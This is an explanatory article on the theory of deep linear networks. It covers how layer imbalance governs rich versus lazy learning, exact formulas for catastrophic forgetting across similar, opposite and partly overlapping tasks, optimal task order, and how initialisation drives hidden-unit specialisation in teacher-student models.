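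| Imbalance λ | Half-time for s = 2 | Half-time for s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 6.21 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Imbalance also makes exact reversals possible. Since w₂² always equals w₁² + λ, w₂ can never reach zero if λ is positive. The smaller weight, w₁, can pass through zero and change sign, because w₂ multiplies its gradient and stays nonzero. A negative λ has the same effect with the layers swapped.

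The sign of λ determines which layer ends up with the task's structure. In the final W₁ᵀW₁, each mode has the weight ½(√(λ² + 4s²) − λ). This is s when λ = 0, about s²/λ when λ is large and positive, and about |λ| for every mode when λ is large and negative, so in the last case the hidden similarities no longer reflect the task's structure. In the earlier example of teaching the trained network a new property of the oak, a large positive λ raises the rose's value for that property from 0.37 to 0.67 and the canary's from 0.14 to 0.33. These higher values equal the fraction of the oak's three original properties that each item shares. With a large negative λ, neither item receives any of the new property. Dominé and colleagues also found in simulations that generalisation of a new feature to untrained items improved as λ increased.

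A large positive λ can therefore produce useful hidden representations in a network that counts as lazy. When the input and output layers are equally wide, W₂W₂ᵀ stays close to λI and dominates the kernel, so the kernel hardly changes. The small weights in W₁ still adapt to the task but contribute little to the kernel. Dominé and colleagues call this the semi-structured lazy regime.

With layers of different widths, a large imbalance of the wrong sign delays rich learning instead of preventing it:

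| Shape of the network | Large negative λ | λ near zero | Large positive λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer outputs than inputs | Delayed rich | Rich | Lazy |
| As many outputs as inputs | Lazy | Rich | Lazy |
| More outputs than inputs | Lazy | Rich | Delayed rich |

At first, the layer with the larger weights barely changes direction, so the other layer does the learning. In a network with fewer outputs than inputs, if the output weights are larger, the input weights can learn the whole task alone, and the network stays in the lazy regime. If the input weights are larger, they pass on only some directions of the input, and no choice of output weights can recover the rest. The network quickly learns what it can from those directions, then slowly turns the input weights towards the directions the task requires.

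In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024) solved the simplest case, a network with many inputs, one hidden unit and one output. With a large negative λ, the rate of the quick phase is |λ|/τ and the rate of the turning is about s²/(|λ|τ), so for s = 2 and λ = −100 the turning is about 2,500 times slower. They also showed that the delay depends on having a narrow hidden layer. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, a large imbalance of either sign makes the network lazy.

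### How closely ordinary networks match the assumption

Networks usually start with random weights, which are not exactly λ-balanced. Dominé and colleagues calculated the average imbalance for several common initialisation methods. LeCun initialisation, for example, gives each weight a variance of one divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The average λ is then the number of outputs divided by the number of hidden units, minus one. With 80 hidden units and 120 outputs, it is 0.5.

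They also proved that every entry of W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ approaches its value in λI as the layers become wider, but small deviations in many entries add up. In the network with 80 hidden units, the off-diagonal entries typically differ from zero by only 0.16, but the imbalance along different directions of the hidden layer varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Widening all three layers in proportion does not reduce that spread, so a single λ describes ordinary starting weights only roughly, even in very wide networks.

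Unequal learning rates can have a similar effect to unequal weights. In the model of Kunin and colleagues, the conserved quantity is η₁w₂² − η₂w₁², where η₁ and η₂ are the learning rates of the first and second layers. The best learning rates may depend on how long training lasts. *Balancing Learning Rates Across Layers* (2026) solved the first two gradient steps of linear networks exactly. Equal rates gave a higher error than unequal ones after the first step, but in sufficiently wide networks they were locally optimal after the second.

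The sign of λ can affect ReLU networks differently from linear ones. In 2024 experiments, Kunin and colleagues found that small starting weights with a positive imbalance, which make many linear networks lazy, produced especially rapid feature learning in a two-layer ReLU network. The direction of a unit's input weights determines which inputs activate it, and small input weights can change direction quickly, so the network's features changed a lot while its weights moved very little.

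Dominé and colleagues showed that training a linear network to convergence on a second task can overwrite the first task's map whatever the value of λ. The regime still affects how the network converges. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) compared deep linear networks of several widths on sequences of tasks and found that rich and lazy networks still behaved differently from each other as width increased.

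## What a network forgets when it learns the next task

With whitened inputs, a deep linear network that learns one task and then another forgets the first by half the squared distance between the two tasks' input-output correlation matrices. Both matrices depend only on the data, so researchers can calculate the forgetting before training starts. When each task uses only some of the input directions, forgetting also depends on the angle between the two tasks' directions, and the network can forget the first task even if one set of weights would solve both.

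### Deriving the formula

Write Σᵢ for the input-output correlation matrix of task i and W for the network's map from input to output, W₂W₁. The loss on task i is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. Multiplying out the square gives

Lᵢ(W) = ½ tr(WΣˣWᵀ) − tr(WΣᵢᵀ) + ½⟨|y|²⟩

where tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries and the angle brackets denote an average over the examples.

The first premise is that the inputs are whitened in every task. Σˣ is then the identity matrix, and the first term becomes ½‖W‖², half the sum of the squared entries of W. Completing the square leaves

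Lᵢ(W) = ½‖W − Σᵢ‖² + cᵢ

The constant cᵢ is the error that remains under the best linear map, for instance because the targets are noisy.

The second premise is that both tasks use the same output units, so the same W answers for both. The third and fourth are that the weights are balanced and that training on the second task, j, continues to convergence. The network then ends with W = Σⱼ whatever it knew before, unless the new task exactly reverses part of the old one. Substituting Σⱼ for W gives the result that Braun and colleagues published in 2022:

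Lᵢ after task j = ½‖Σⱼ − Σᵢ‖² + cᵢ

The loss on task i was cᵢ just after the network learned it, so the forgetting is ½‖Σⱼ − Σᵢ‖². In the paper's simulations, this formula matched the forgetting in linear networks, while networks with tanh or ReLU activations typically forgot more.

The balance premise matters less than the others. With whitened inputs, only one map minimises the loss, so any linear network that reaches the minimum forgets the same amount. Dominé and colleagues derived the same expression for unbalanced layers, and it also holds for a single layer of weights. Depth and starting weights affect how the network reaches the minimum.

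Training on a third task, k, after tasks i and j changes the loss on task i by ½‖Σₖ − Σᵢ‖² − ½‖Σⱼ − Σᵢ‖². If task k is closer to task i than task j is, this change is negative, and the network recovers some of the performance it had lost on task i.

### Similar tasks, opposite tasks and real conflict

Suppose each task has one mode of strength s. Let the similarity γ be the overlap of the two input patterns times the overlap of the two output patterns, so that it runs from −1 to 1. Then

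forgetting = ½(s² + s² − 2s²γ) = s²(1 − γ)

Forgetting falls steadily as similarity grows, from 2s² for opposite tasks to s² for unrelated ones and zero for identical ones. An untrained network, whose output is always zero, has an error of ½s² on the first task. After learning an unrelated second task, a network therefore does worse on the first task than an untrained one, because it has lost the old answers and also produces the new task's answers to the old inputs. The first round of training leaves a net benefit only if the similarity between the tasks is above one half.

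In the earlier example of living things, if a second task teaches that salmon fly and canaries swim, one mode of strength 0.5 reverses, and the formula gives ½ × (2 × 0.5)² = 0.5. Counting errors gives the same answer, because two of the four items each have two wrong properties, for a loss of 1 on each of those items and an average of 0.5 across all four. The untrained network's loss on the whole table was 1.5.

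Part of this loss comes from conflict between the tasks. With whitened inputs and a shared output, any two tasks with different correlation matrices require different answers to the same inputs, so no memory of the first task would let the network fit both. If the network trained on both tasks together, with equal weight, it would learn the average of Σ₁ and Σ₂. The extra error on each task would be ⅛‖Σ₂ − Σ₁‖², a quarter of the forgetting under sequential training.

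In the doctoral thesis *Preserving knowledge during learning*, Braun (2024) derived exact rules for learning new material in deep linear networks without losing the old. According to the thesis, common methods that replay old examples or penalise changes to important weights either need rapidly growing memory and computation or fail to learn representations that capture the structure of experience. The theory also predicts that any successful rule must keep altering the representations of old knowledge. In a brain-imaging study of people learning relations, Braun found that a single experience could reorganise existing representations in this way.

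The forgetting formula contains no terms for hidden units. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) criticises linear analyses in general, including a 2025 one that also found opposed tasks to be the most harmful, for predicting which tasks cause forgetting without explaining what happens to the representations.

### Unlearning first, learning second

The one-mode equation gives the time course. Take two tasks with one mode each, both of strength 2, whose input patterns are at right angles and whose output patterns are too. The first mode has been fully learned, and the second starts at 0.001. Because the inputs are whitened, the second task's data still contain the first task's input pattern, now with a target of zero. Setting s to zero in the one-mode equation gives

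τ da₁/dt = −2a₁², so a₁(t) = 2/(1 + 4t/τ)

while the second mode follows the usual S-shaped curve. With τ = 1:

| Time on second task | First mode | Second mode | Loss on first task | Loss on second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.001 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.50 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1.28 | 1.98 |
| 1.9 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 2.06 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 1.98 | 3.66 | 0.01 |

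By time 1, the network has lost 80% of the first mode and learned under 3% of the second. The loss on the first task rises towards 2 as the old outputs fade, then towards 4 as the new ones appear. In a one-layer network, both changes happen at the same time.

The old mode decays more and more slowly, because its rate of decay is proportional to the square of its remaining strength. At time 10 it still has a strength of 0.05, about fifty times its value before any training. If training on the first task resumed then, the mode would reach half strength in 0.9 time units, compared with 1.9 originally. This may be one reason networks that fail a test of old material can often relearn it quickly. The formula doesn't capture this effect because it assumes full convergence, which would take endless training and leave no trace of the old mode.

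### Reversing and revising what the network knows

When canary and salmon swap flying and swimming, a balanced two-layer network stalls at a saddle point until noise pushes it away. During the stall, its loss is 0.125 on both the old and the new facts, a quarter of its loss on the old facts after full forgetting.

A small imbalance λ between the layers is enough to let the mode through. Integrating the one-mode equation from 0.5 down to −0.25, halfway from zero to the new value, gives these times for τ = 1:

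| Network | Time to learn half of the reversed mode |
|---|---|
| Two layers, λ = 0 | Never |
| Two layers, λ = 0.000001 | 28.3 |
| Two layers, λ = 0.01 | 9.9 |
| Two layers, λ = 1 | 1.3 |
| One layer | 1.4 |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/λ, so even a tiny imbalance ends it in reasonable time. Dominé and colleagues found the same catastrophic slowing at λ = 0 in simulations in 2024. They suggest that the way speed varies with λ could help explain why animals differ in how they relearn reversed associations.

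Braun and colleagues also asked whether old knowledge helps when a new task has the same structure. Their network first learned eight living things, each with eight features, arranged in a tree with three levels. When they then swapped two neighbouring branches, such as the two fish, the change was an exact reversal and produced the same stall. When they instead replaced the features with a new set, arranged in a similar tree of colours, the network did not stall, but it learned the colours no faster than a network that started from random weights of similar size.

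The modes of the two trees had almost the same strengths, but this similarity did not speed up learning. Any head start over a network with very small weights came from the size of the existing weights, and large balanced weights that encode no knowledge also provide one. In this model, gradient descent has to build the second map from the second tree's own input and output patterns. It cannot reuse the shape the two trees share, whereas a person who knows how one family tree works can probably use that knowledge to learn another.

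### Tasks that use different inputs

Whitening makes every task use every input direction, but real tasks often use only some of them. A pedestrian detector trained in one country may get few examples of the scenes common in another, even though the correct answers are consistent between the two. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies this case in a one-layer linear model with more weights than each task can determine. It assumes that a single set of weights, w*, solves all the tasks, so the tasks do not conflict.

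The result is easiest to derive with one input per task. Let x₁ and x₂ be inputs of length 1 separated by an angle θ. Gradient descent on one input can change the weights only along that input, so it stops at the nearest weights that give the right answer.

1. After the first task, the output for x₁ is correct. The remaining error in the weights, w* − w, is at right angles to x₁. Call its length in the plane of the two inputs c.
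2. The error on x₂ is then c sin θ, up to its sign. To remove it, gradient descent adds c sin θ times x₂ to the weights.
3. The overlap between x₁ and x₂ is cos θ, so this update changes the output for x₁ by c sin θ cos θ.

The squared error on the first task is therefore c² cos²θ sin²θ. It is zero when θ is 0°, where there is nothing left to learn, and when θ is 90°, where learning about x₂ does not affect x₁. It peaks at c²/4 when θ is 45°.

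For tasks with many inputs, Evron and colleagues compare two tasks using principal angles, which are the angles between the subspaces spanned by each task's inputs. They prove that learning one task after the other causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle is 0° or 90°. This includes the case where one task's inputs span every direction that the other's do.

The two results use different notions of similarity. In the whitened formula, tasks share their inputs and differ in the required answers, so forgetting falls steadily with similarity. Here they share a rule and differ in their inputs, so forgetting peaks in the middle. (Some nonlinear networks also forget most at intermediate similarity, but for reasons that involve their hidden units.)

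Repeating the tasks moves the peak. Each further round of fitting multiplies the remaining weight error by cos θ, so after n cycles through both tasks the squared error on the first is c²(cos²θ)²ⁿ⁻¹ sin²θ. As multiples of c²:

| Angle | After 1 cycle | After 5 cycles | After 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.0015 |
| 45° | 0.25 | 0.0010 | Almost 0 |
| 80° | 0.029 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

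The angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting is about 18° after five cycles and about 6° after fifty. Nearly identical tasks cause little forgetting at first, but it fades slowly because training on each task removes so little of the remaining error. Doan and colleagues had earlier concluded that more similar tasks generally carry a greater risk of forgetting. Evron and colleagues trace that conclusion to a loose upper bound and find that it holds only after the tasks have been repeated.

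Forgetting can be much worse in a long sequence of tasks without repeats. When the data and w* are scaled so that average forgetting cannot exceed 1, there are sequences whose average forgetting comes within about 1/√k of that maximum after k tasks. Consecutive tasks in these sequences are very similar, so the weights hardly approach w*, but the last task differs greatly from most of the earlier ones.

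Repeating the same tasks rules this out. If T tasks (three or more) repeat in a fixed cycle, the average forgetting after k rounds of fitting is at most T²/√k when k exceeds T². If each round picks a task at random, the expected forgetting is at most 9(d − r)/k, where d is the number of weights and r is the average number of directions a task covers. The second bound does not depend on the number of tasks. Both bounds assume that some w* solves every task, since repetition cannot reconcile tasks that contradict each other.

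### A second layer can make the spill-over worse

When inputs partly overlap, depth affects the final amount of forgetting as well as its timing. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are 45° apart and both have the target 1. A one-layer network that has learned x₁ outputs 0.71 for x₂. Training on x₂ raises that output to 1, but also raises the output for x₁ from 1 to 1.21.

A two-layer network that learned x₁ from very small balanced weights ends at 1.27 instead, and its squared error on the first task is about 1.7 times as large. Its first layer has learned features only for the first task, so it initially passes on only the part of x₂ that lies along x₁. Training on the second task strengthens the output weights to raise the response to that part, which also raises the response to x₁ because x₁ passes through in full.

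*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports a similar effect in deep networks. During training on a new task, the weight updates aligned strongly and persistently with the directions in which the old task's loss curves most sharply. The paper argues that, because of this alignment, conclusions from single-layer models cannot be applied directly to deep networks. The bounds for repeated tasks come from a single-layer model, so it is uncertain how far they apply to deep networks.

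### When a second task helps

Training on two tasks at once can improve both. *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) calculates when this happens in deep linear networks trained on noisy data. The two tasks share inputs and a hidden layer but have separate output units, so they never require different answers from the same unit. The paper defines the benefit to task A as how much its error on new data falls when the network also learns task B, with training stopped in each case when that error is lowest.

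When the training data contain random noise of a standard size, a mode is detectable only if its strength exceeds the fourth root of the ratio of outputs to inputs. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the threshold is 0.84.

Suppose each task has one mode of strength s, and q is the overlap between their input patterns. The combined task has two modes. One contains what the tasks share and has strength s√(1 + q), and the other contains their difference and has strength s√(1 − q). If s = 0.8, neither task is learnable alone. Together they have 100 outputs, which raises the threshold for learning to 1. With q = 0.8, the shared mode has a strength of 1.07, slightly above the threshold, so the network can learn something about both tasks. The difference mode has a strength of 0.36, which is below the threshold, so the network cannot tell the tasks apart.

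The same calculation explains interference. Joint training strengthens what the tasks share at the expense of their differences, and task B also adds its own noise. A weak task A has little to lose and benefits from a related task B, especially a strong one. At strength 3, task A benefits from a well-aligned task B but is harmed by a poorly aligned one. At strength 100, task B has almost no effect on task A, and the small effect it has is harmful unless the tasks are very well aligned.

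Lampinen and Ganguli proved that the benefit does not depend on the output patterns. Reversing every answer in task B, which changes q to −q, makes no difference, because task B's separate output weights can change sign to compensate. A task and its exact reverse therefore help each other as much as possible when trained jointly with separate outputs, but cause the greatest possible forgetting when learned in turn on shared outputs. In a 2018 check with leaky ReLU networks, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, the pattern of help and interference was qualitatively the same.

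A network can also learn tasks in sequence without forgetting if each task has separate outputs and the rest of the network stays fixed. In the earlier example, when the trained network learns a new property of the oak, only the weights to that property change, so the network keeps every old fact.

In 2024 Dominé and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning, in which all the weights continue to train. After the first task they rescaled the layers to a chosen λ, without changing the network's input-output map, and then trained on new data. Larger values of λ gave better and faster learning, and performance fell as λ approached zero. A larger λ helps with the new task but does not protect performance on the old one.

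### Which order to learn tasks in

*Optimal Task Order for Continual Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Li and Hiratani, 2025) derives how a single-layer network's final error depends on the order of any number of tasks. In each task, a few hidden factors generate both the inputs and the targets through random matrices, which may be correlated between tasks. Let ρ be the correlation between two tasks' input matrices and r that between their target matrices. The formulas assume many more inputs than factors.

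With two tasks, a network trained on the first already gives ρ times the first task's answer to the second task's inputs. Training corrects the rest, and a fraction ρ of the correction spills back. If an untrained network has a squared error of 1 per task, the error on the first task becomes

ρ²(1 − 2rρ + ρ²)

This expression includes both earlier patterns as special cases. If the inputs match, ρ = 1 and the error is 2(1 − r), which falls linearly as the targets become more alike, as in the whitened formula. If the targets depend on the factors in the same way, r = 1 and the error is ρ²(1 − ρ)², which is zero at ρ = 0 and ρ = 1 and largest at ρ = ½.

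Order starts to matter with three tasks. Arrange A, B and C in a chain, so that neighbours have an input correlation of 0.5 and the two ends have 0.25, and set r = 1 throughout. The total error over the three tasks is then:

| Order | Total error |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.203 |
| B, A, C | 0.200 |
| A, C, B | 0.066 |

In the best order, training on A and C brings the network's answers for B to within an eighth of the correct values before training on B begins. The last correction is therefore small and causes little forgetting. In the order A, B, C, the last correction is four times as large.

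Li and Hiratani derived two rules of thumb from their general formula. The first is to start with the least typical tasks and finish with the most typical. The second is to put dissimilar tasks next to each other. In a chain of five tasks, going straight from one end to the other was consistently among the worst orders, and the best orders had about a seventh of the error of the worst. The second rule agrees with a 2022 experiment by Bell and Lawrence, who had expected moving between similar tasks to work best.

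The rules hold on average, and the first depends on the tasks being fairly similar overall. When the average correlation was positive but small, finishing with the most typical task no longer gave a reliable advantage. Both rules carried over to nonlinear image classifiers on three standard datasets, where orders that followed them beat random orders and orders that followed the opposite rules. To apply the rules, Li and Hiratani first had to train a network on each task and measure how well it did on the others, so the method needs data from every task in advance. The theory also assumes that the network learns each task once, to convergence.

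## Specialised hidden units, task similarity and forgetting

The relationship between task similarity and forgetting can depend on how a network has divided the first task among its hidden units. In several small networks that used only one hidden unit for the first task, forgetting peaked when the second task was moderately similar to the first. In others, where several units shared the first task, forgetting fell steadily as similarity increased. A network's starting weights strongly influence whether it uses one unit or several, and analysing a linear network with two hidden units shows why.

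A hidden unit specialises when it carries a feature alone while the other units stay inactive. Suppose a task has one mode of strength 1 and the network has two hidden units. The network gives the right answers if one unit contributes 1 and the other 0, and also if each contributes 0.5. Only the first solution is specialised, but both give the same outputs, so they have the same error on the task.

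Module specialisation differs from the specialisation of hidden units. A specialised module learns only one structure in the data, but it may use many active units to do so. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction because it studies how few active units a network uses, while most work on modular networks studies what a part of the network responds to.

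### Conflicting results on similarity

In 2020 Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu trained several kinds of image classifier on pairs of tasks and found that forgetting was greatest when the two tasks were moderately similar. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) reproduced the pattern in a two-layer ReLU network with only eight hidden units. The network first learned to tell T-shirts from high heels. The second task blended those images and labels with ones from a task about long-sleeved shirts and trainers. Forgetting was worst when the two were mixed about equally.

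Jarvis and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Goodfellow and colleagues for the more traditional expectation that forgetting falls steadily as tasks become more similar. Two papers from 2026 also report a steady fall. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, the network forgot more when the last task in a sequence shared fewer classes with the first. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks*, forgetting grew as the second task changed from a copy of the first to its exact reverse.

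In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis written in 2023, Graham (2026) found neither pattern. The agents learned routes through graphs by storing a value for every action in a table, without a neural network. Over a hundred trials, forgetting varied widely, and similarity had no statistically significant effect of its own.

These studies measure similarity on different scales. In the resistor networks, the least similar task is the opposite of the first, while in the image blends it is only a different task. Changing the blend changes both the inputs and the correct answers. Tasks can also be similar in more than one way, and *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) uses a linear model to separate similarity in input features from similarity in how the output uses them. Some of the disagreement may therefore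 come from what each study varied. To find out what else matters, researchers need a model in which they can control similarity exactly.

### Two teachers and one student

Lee and colleagues built such a model in 2021. Each task has its own teacher, a small network with fixed random weights that supplies the correct answers, and a student network learns from those answers. In the simplest version, each teacher has one hidden unit and the student has two, which is enough to learn both tasks perfectly. The activation is erf(x/√2), an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Each input consists of 10,000 independent random numbers, and every training step uses a new example.

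The similarity γ is the overlap between the two teachers' input weights. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. The student uses the same input weights for both tasks but has a separate set of output weights, called a head, for each. The first head stays fixed during the second task, so all forgetting comes from changes in the shared input weights.

When the number of inputs is very large, the student's average behaviour depends only on its output weights and on the overlaps between the input weights of students and teachers. Lee and colleagues derived differential equations for these quantities, and the solutions closely matched simulations. Forgetting was small at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and largest in between. With identical teachers, the error on the first task rose quickly after the switch because the second head started from new random weights, but the error then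 fell again.

Similarity also affected how well the student learned the second task. A student whose second teacher resembled the first improved faster at the start but then plateaued. Only students whose two teachers were nearly unrelated left the plateau during the simulation. A student starting from random weights would have learned any of these second tasks without difficulty, so the weights learned on the first task hindered learning on the second.

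Lee and colleagues simulated students with 1,000 hidden units and teachers with 250 to vary the similarity of two tasks' features separately from the similarity of their output weights. For example, telling odd digits from even ones could use the same features as telling small digits from large ones, but with different output weights. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could use the same output weights. With one kind of similarity held fixed, forgetting usually peaked at an intermediate value of the other. For a given total similarity, forgetting was worst when the two kinds were about equal.

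The result also depended on when forgetting was measured. In small students with ReLU units, the curve had a hump soon after the switch, but by the end of the second task it fell steadily. Studies that measure forgetting early could therefore get different results from studies that measure it late, even for the same network.

### Reusing a trained unit or activating a spare one

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain the hump by following the student's two hidden units. The title refers to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark about people who have only a hammer and treat everything as a nail. The explanation assumes that one unit specialises on the first teacher and the other stays nearly inactive. The student can then learn the second task by reusing the trained unit, by activating the spare one, or by a mixture of the two:

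- If the teachers are unrelated, the student activates the spare unit and leaves the trained one almost unchanged, so it forgets little.
- If the teachers are identical, the student reuses the trained unit, which already has the right input weights, so it again forgets little.
- If the teachers are moderately similar, the trained unit is useful but not quite right. The student changes it to fit the second teacher and makes up the difference with the spare unit. The first head still relies on the trained unit, so the error on the first task rises.

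The solutions of the differential equations showed both tendencies just after the switch. The size of the trained unit's weights changed faster when the teachers were more similar, and the spare unit grew faster when they were less similar. Reusing the trained unit also causes less forgetting as similarity grows. If that unit turned completely towards the second teacher, the error on the first task would be 0.33 at γ = 0, 0.17 at γ = 0.5 and zero at γ = 1.

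A simplified calculation shows how these opposing trends produce a peak. Suppose the units are linear, the spare unit is still silent, and the new output weights adapt much faster than the input weights. The best output weight on the trained unit is then γ, the overlap between what the unit detects and what the second task requires. The remaining error is at right angles to the unit's input weights and has size √(1 − γ²). The gradient that turns the unit is the product of the two, γ√(1 − γ²). It is 0.29 at γ = 0.3, 0.50 at γ = 0.7 and 0.30 at γ = 0.95, and it is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1. The peak is at 45°, as in the single-layer regression model, but here the tasks interfere because they share a hidden unit rather than because their inputs overlap. This calculation gives only the initial push on the trained unit, not the final amount of forgetting.

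In 2022 Lee and colleagues also looked for reuse of hidden units in a two-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They measured each unit's importance by how much the test error rose when they switched it off. One or two units dominated at the end of the first task, and these units mattered more for the second task when it was more similar to the first. The measure is coarser than the overlaps in the teacher-student model, because it shows which units the network uses but not how their weights change.

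### A race between two pathways

The explanation depends on the student having specialised during the first task. In 2019, Goldt and colleagues found that students with sigmoidal units specialise while those with ReLU units do not, which suggested that the activation function determines whether a student specialises. In 2025, Jarvis and colleagues obtained a specialised ReLU student and an unspecialised erf student by changing only how the weights were initialised. They used a deep linear network to find out which property of the initial weights matters.

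Their network has two linear hidden units and one output, and its task has a single mode of strength s and input variance d. Each hidden unit, with its input weights and its output weight, forms a pathway from input to output. If a₁ and a₂ are the amounts of the mode that the two pathways carry, learning stops when a₁ + a₂ = s/d. Each pathway keeps its own conserved imbalance between output and input weights, λ₁ or λ₂. Assuming that the input weights align early with the task's input pattern, each pathway follows the one-mode equation, with an error that depends on both:

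τ da₁/dt = √(λ₁² + 4a₁²) (s − d(a₁ + a₂))

τ da₂/dt = √(λ₂² + 4a₂²) (s − d(a₁ + a₂))

The pathways therefore compete to remove the same error. A pathway's escaping time is when it first carries a small, fixed amount of the mode, and its hitting time is when it comes within a small, fixed distance of its final value. The network specialises if the faster pathway's hitting time comes before the slower pathway's escaping time.

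For a pathway that learns alone, both times have exact formulas. With λ positive, write a = (λ/2) sinh z, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The equation for z is then simple enough to integrate:

τ dz/dt = 2s − λd sinh z

The solution contains time only through the exponential e^(kt/τ), where

k = √(4s² + λ²d²)

For s = d = 1, k is 2 when λ = 0 and √13 (about 3.61) when λ = 3. Near the end of learning, the remaining error shrinks at rate k/τ, so it shrinks about 1.8 times as fast in the imbalanced pathway.

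Jarvis and colleagues use k to explain why imbalance speeds up learning, but most of the advantage comes at the start. If a pathway begins with a = 0.001 and τ = 1, its initial speed is 0.002 when λ = 0 and 3 when λ = 3. With both thresholds set at 0.05, the times for each pathway alone are:

| Imbalance λ | k | Escaping time | Hitting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.98 | 4.93 |
| 3 | 3.61 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

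The imbalanced pathway has almost finished learning by time 0.90, when the balanced one is still close to zero. Weights change only in response to error, and almost none is left after that point. The balanced pathway therefore grows from 0.001 to just 0.0019 and then stops, although it would have learned the whole mode on its own.

The faster pathway's curve and its two times come from closed-form expressions. The slower pathway's curve has no such expression, because the error that drives it changes as the faster pathway learns. Jarvis and colleagues therefore integrated the slower pathway's equation numerically, using the faster pathway's exact curve to calculate the remaining error. At each step they calculated how much longer the slower pathway would need to escape. If it was always at least one full pass through the data away from escaping, they counted the network as specialised. They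 repeated this for imbalances of up to 100 in the faster pathway and up to 20 in the slower one. Specialisation became more likely as the faster pathway's imbalance grew and less likely as the slower pathway's imbalance grew.

The final division of the work does not require numerical integration. Both pathways respond to the same error, so their values of z rise by the same amount during training. When both imbalances are much larger than the starting strengths, the final shares are therefore proportional to the imbalances. For s = d = 1 and starting strengths of 0.001:

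| λ of faster pathway | λ of slower pathway | Final a, faster | Final a, slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Specialisation depends on the pathways starting differently. A large imbalance does not cause it by itself. In the last row, both pathways have a large imbalance, and they share the mode equally. Two balanced pathways can also specialise if one starts much stronger than the other, because their final shares are proportional to their starting strengths.

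Hidden units can also specialise without rich learning. Jarvis and colleagues consider only pathways whose output weight starts larger than their input weights, and cite earlier work linking this initialisation to feature learning. That link holds for some nonlinear networks, but a linear network with many inputs and one output is lazy when λ is large and positive, and a single hidden unit can still learn the whole task.

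### Testing the prediction in nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear student with two hidden units, Jarvis and colleagues set the starting output weights to r cos θ and r sin θ, where r controls their overall size and θ controls how evenly they are divided. At θ = 0 one unit has all the output weight, and at θ = π/4 the two units have equal amounts. If the input weights are much smaller than the output weights, each unit's imbalance is close to its squared output weight. The linear theory then predicts that the larger unit's final share will be 100% at θ = 0, about 85% at π/8 and 50% at π/4.

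They measured specialisation by entropy, which is lowest when one unit dominates and highest when the units contribute equally. One version uses the output weights. If pᵢ is unit i's share of their total absolute size, then

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

With two units, H is 0 if one unit has the whole share, 0.33 if the shares are 90% and 10%, and 0.69 if they are equal. A second version uses the squared size of each unit's input weights. A third multiplies each unit's two shares, because a unit has no effect if its weights in either layer are zero.

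They then trained students on a one-unit teacher, using starting weights with five angles and many sizes. The angle θ affected the final entropy most, for both erf and ReLU units, but the sizes of the weights in the two layers also mattered. These results agree with the linear theory about which starting weights favour specialisation, though not necessarily about the exact shares.

Two further experiments used networks much larger than the theory covers. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called a code, and reconstructs the image from them. The code is disentangled if each number tracks one property, such as an object's colour or size. Jarvis and colleagues trained such networks on images of three-dimensional shapes. They multiplied the usual starting weights of the encoder's earlier layers by a gain g and those of its last layer by 1/g. They tried values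 of g between 0.3 and 3, with four random seeds for each. Smaller values of g, which make the last layer's starting weights relatively larger, gave more disentangled codes, while the reconstruction error hardly changed. Jarvis and colleagues call this result preliminary. It is consistent with the theory, but the encoder had five layers, ReLU units and a loss that itself encourages disentanglement, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the race between pathways.

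The other experiment comes closer to the definition of unit specialisation because it counted active units. It used an autoencoder with 2,048 ReLU hidden units, trained to reproduce a 16-number code for handwritten digits. The starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.001/v in the encoder and 0.001v in the decoder. As v increased, each hidden unit responded to fewer of the 60,000 images on average, although the loss had no term that rewarded sparse activity. In a second autoencoder, whose loss included such a term, changing v had no effect. Each result is an average over ten runs.

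### Two shapes of forgetting curve

Jarvis and colleagues next returned to the student with two teachers and varied the starting weights of both heads. The caption and the text of the paper disagree about which curve belongs to which case. According to the text, the cases are:

| After the first task | Start of the second head | Forgetting as similarity grows |
|---|---|---|
| Units share the task | Student remains unspecialised | Falls steadily |
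| One unit specialised | Large and uneven | Falls steadily |
| One unit specialised | Evenly divided | Peaks at intermediate similarity |

In the first case there is no spare unit to activate, so the student reuses its whole hidden layer for the second task and forgets less the more similar the tasks are. In the second case there is a spare unit, but the large, uneven head leads the student to reuse the trained one. In this account, specialisation is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the hump. The curves also took various other shapes across 45 combinations of angles for the two heads.

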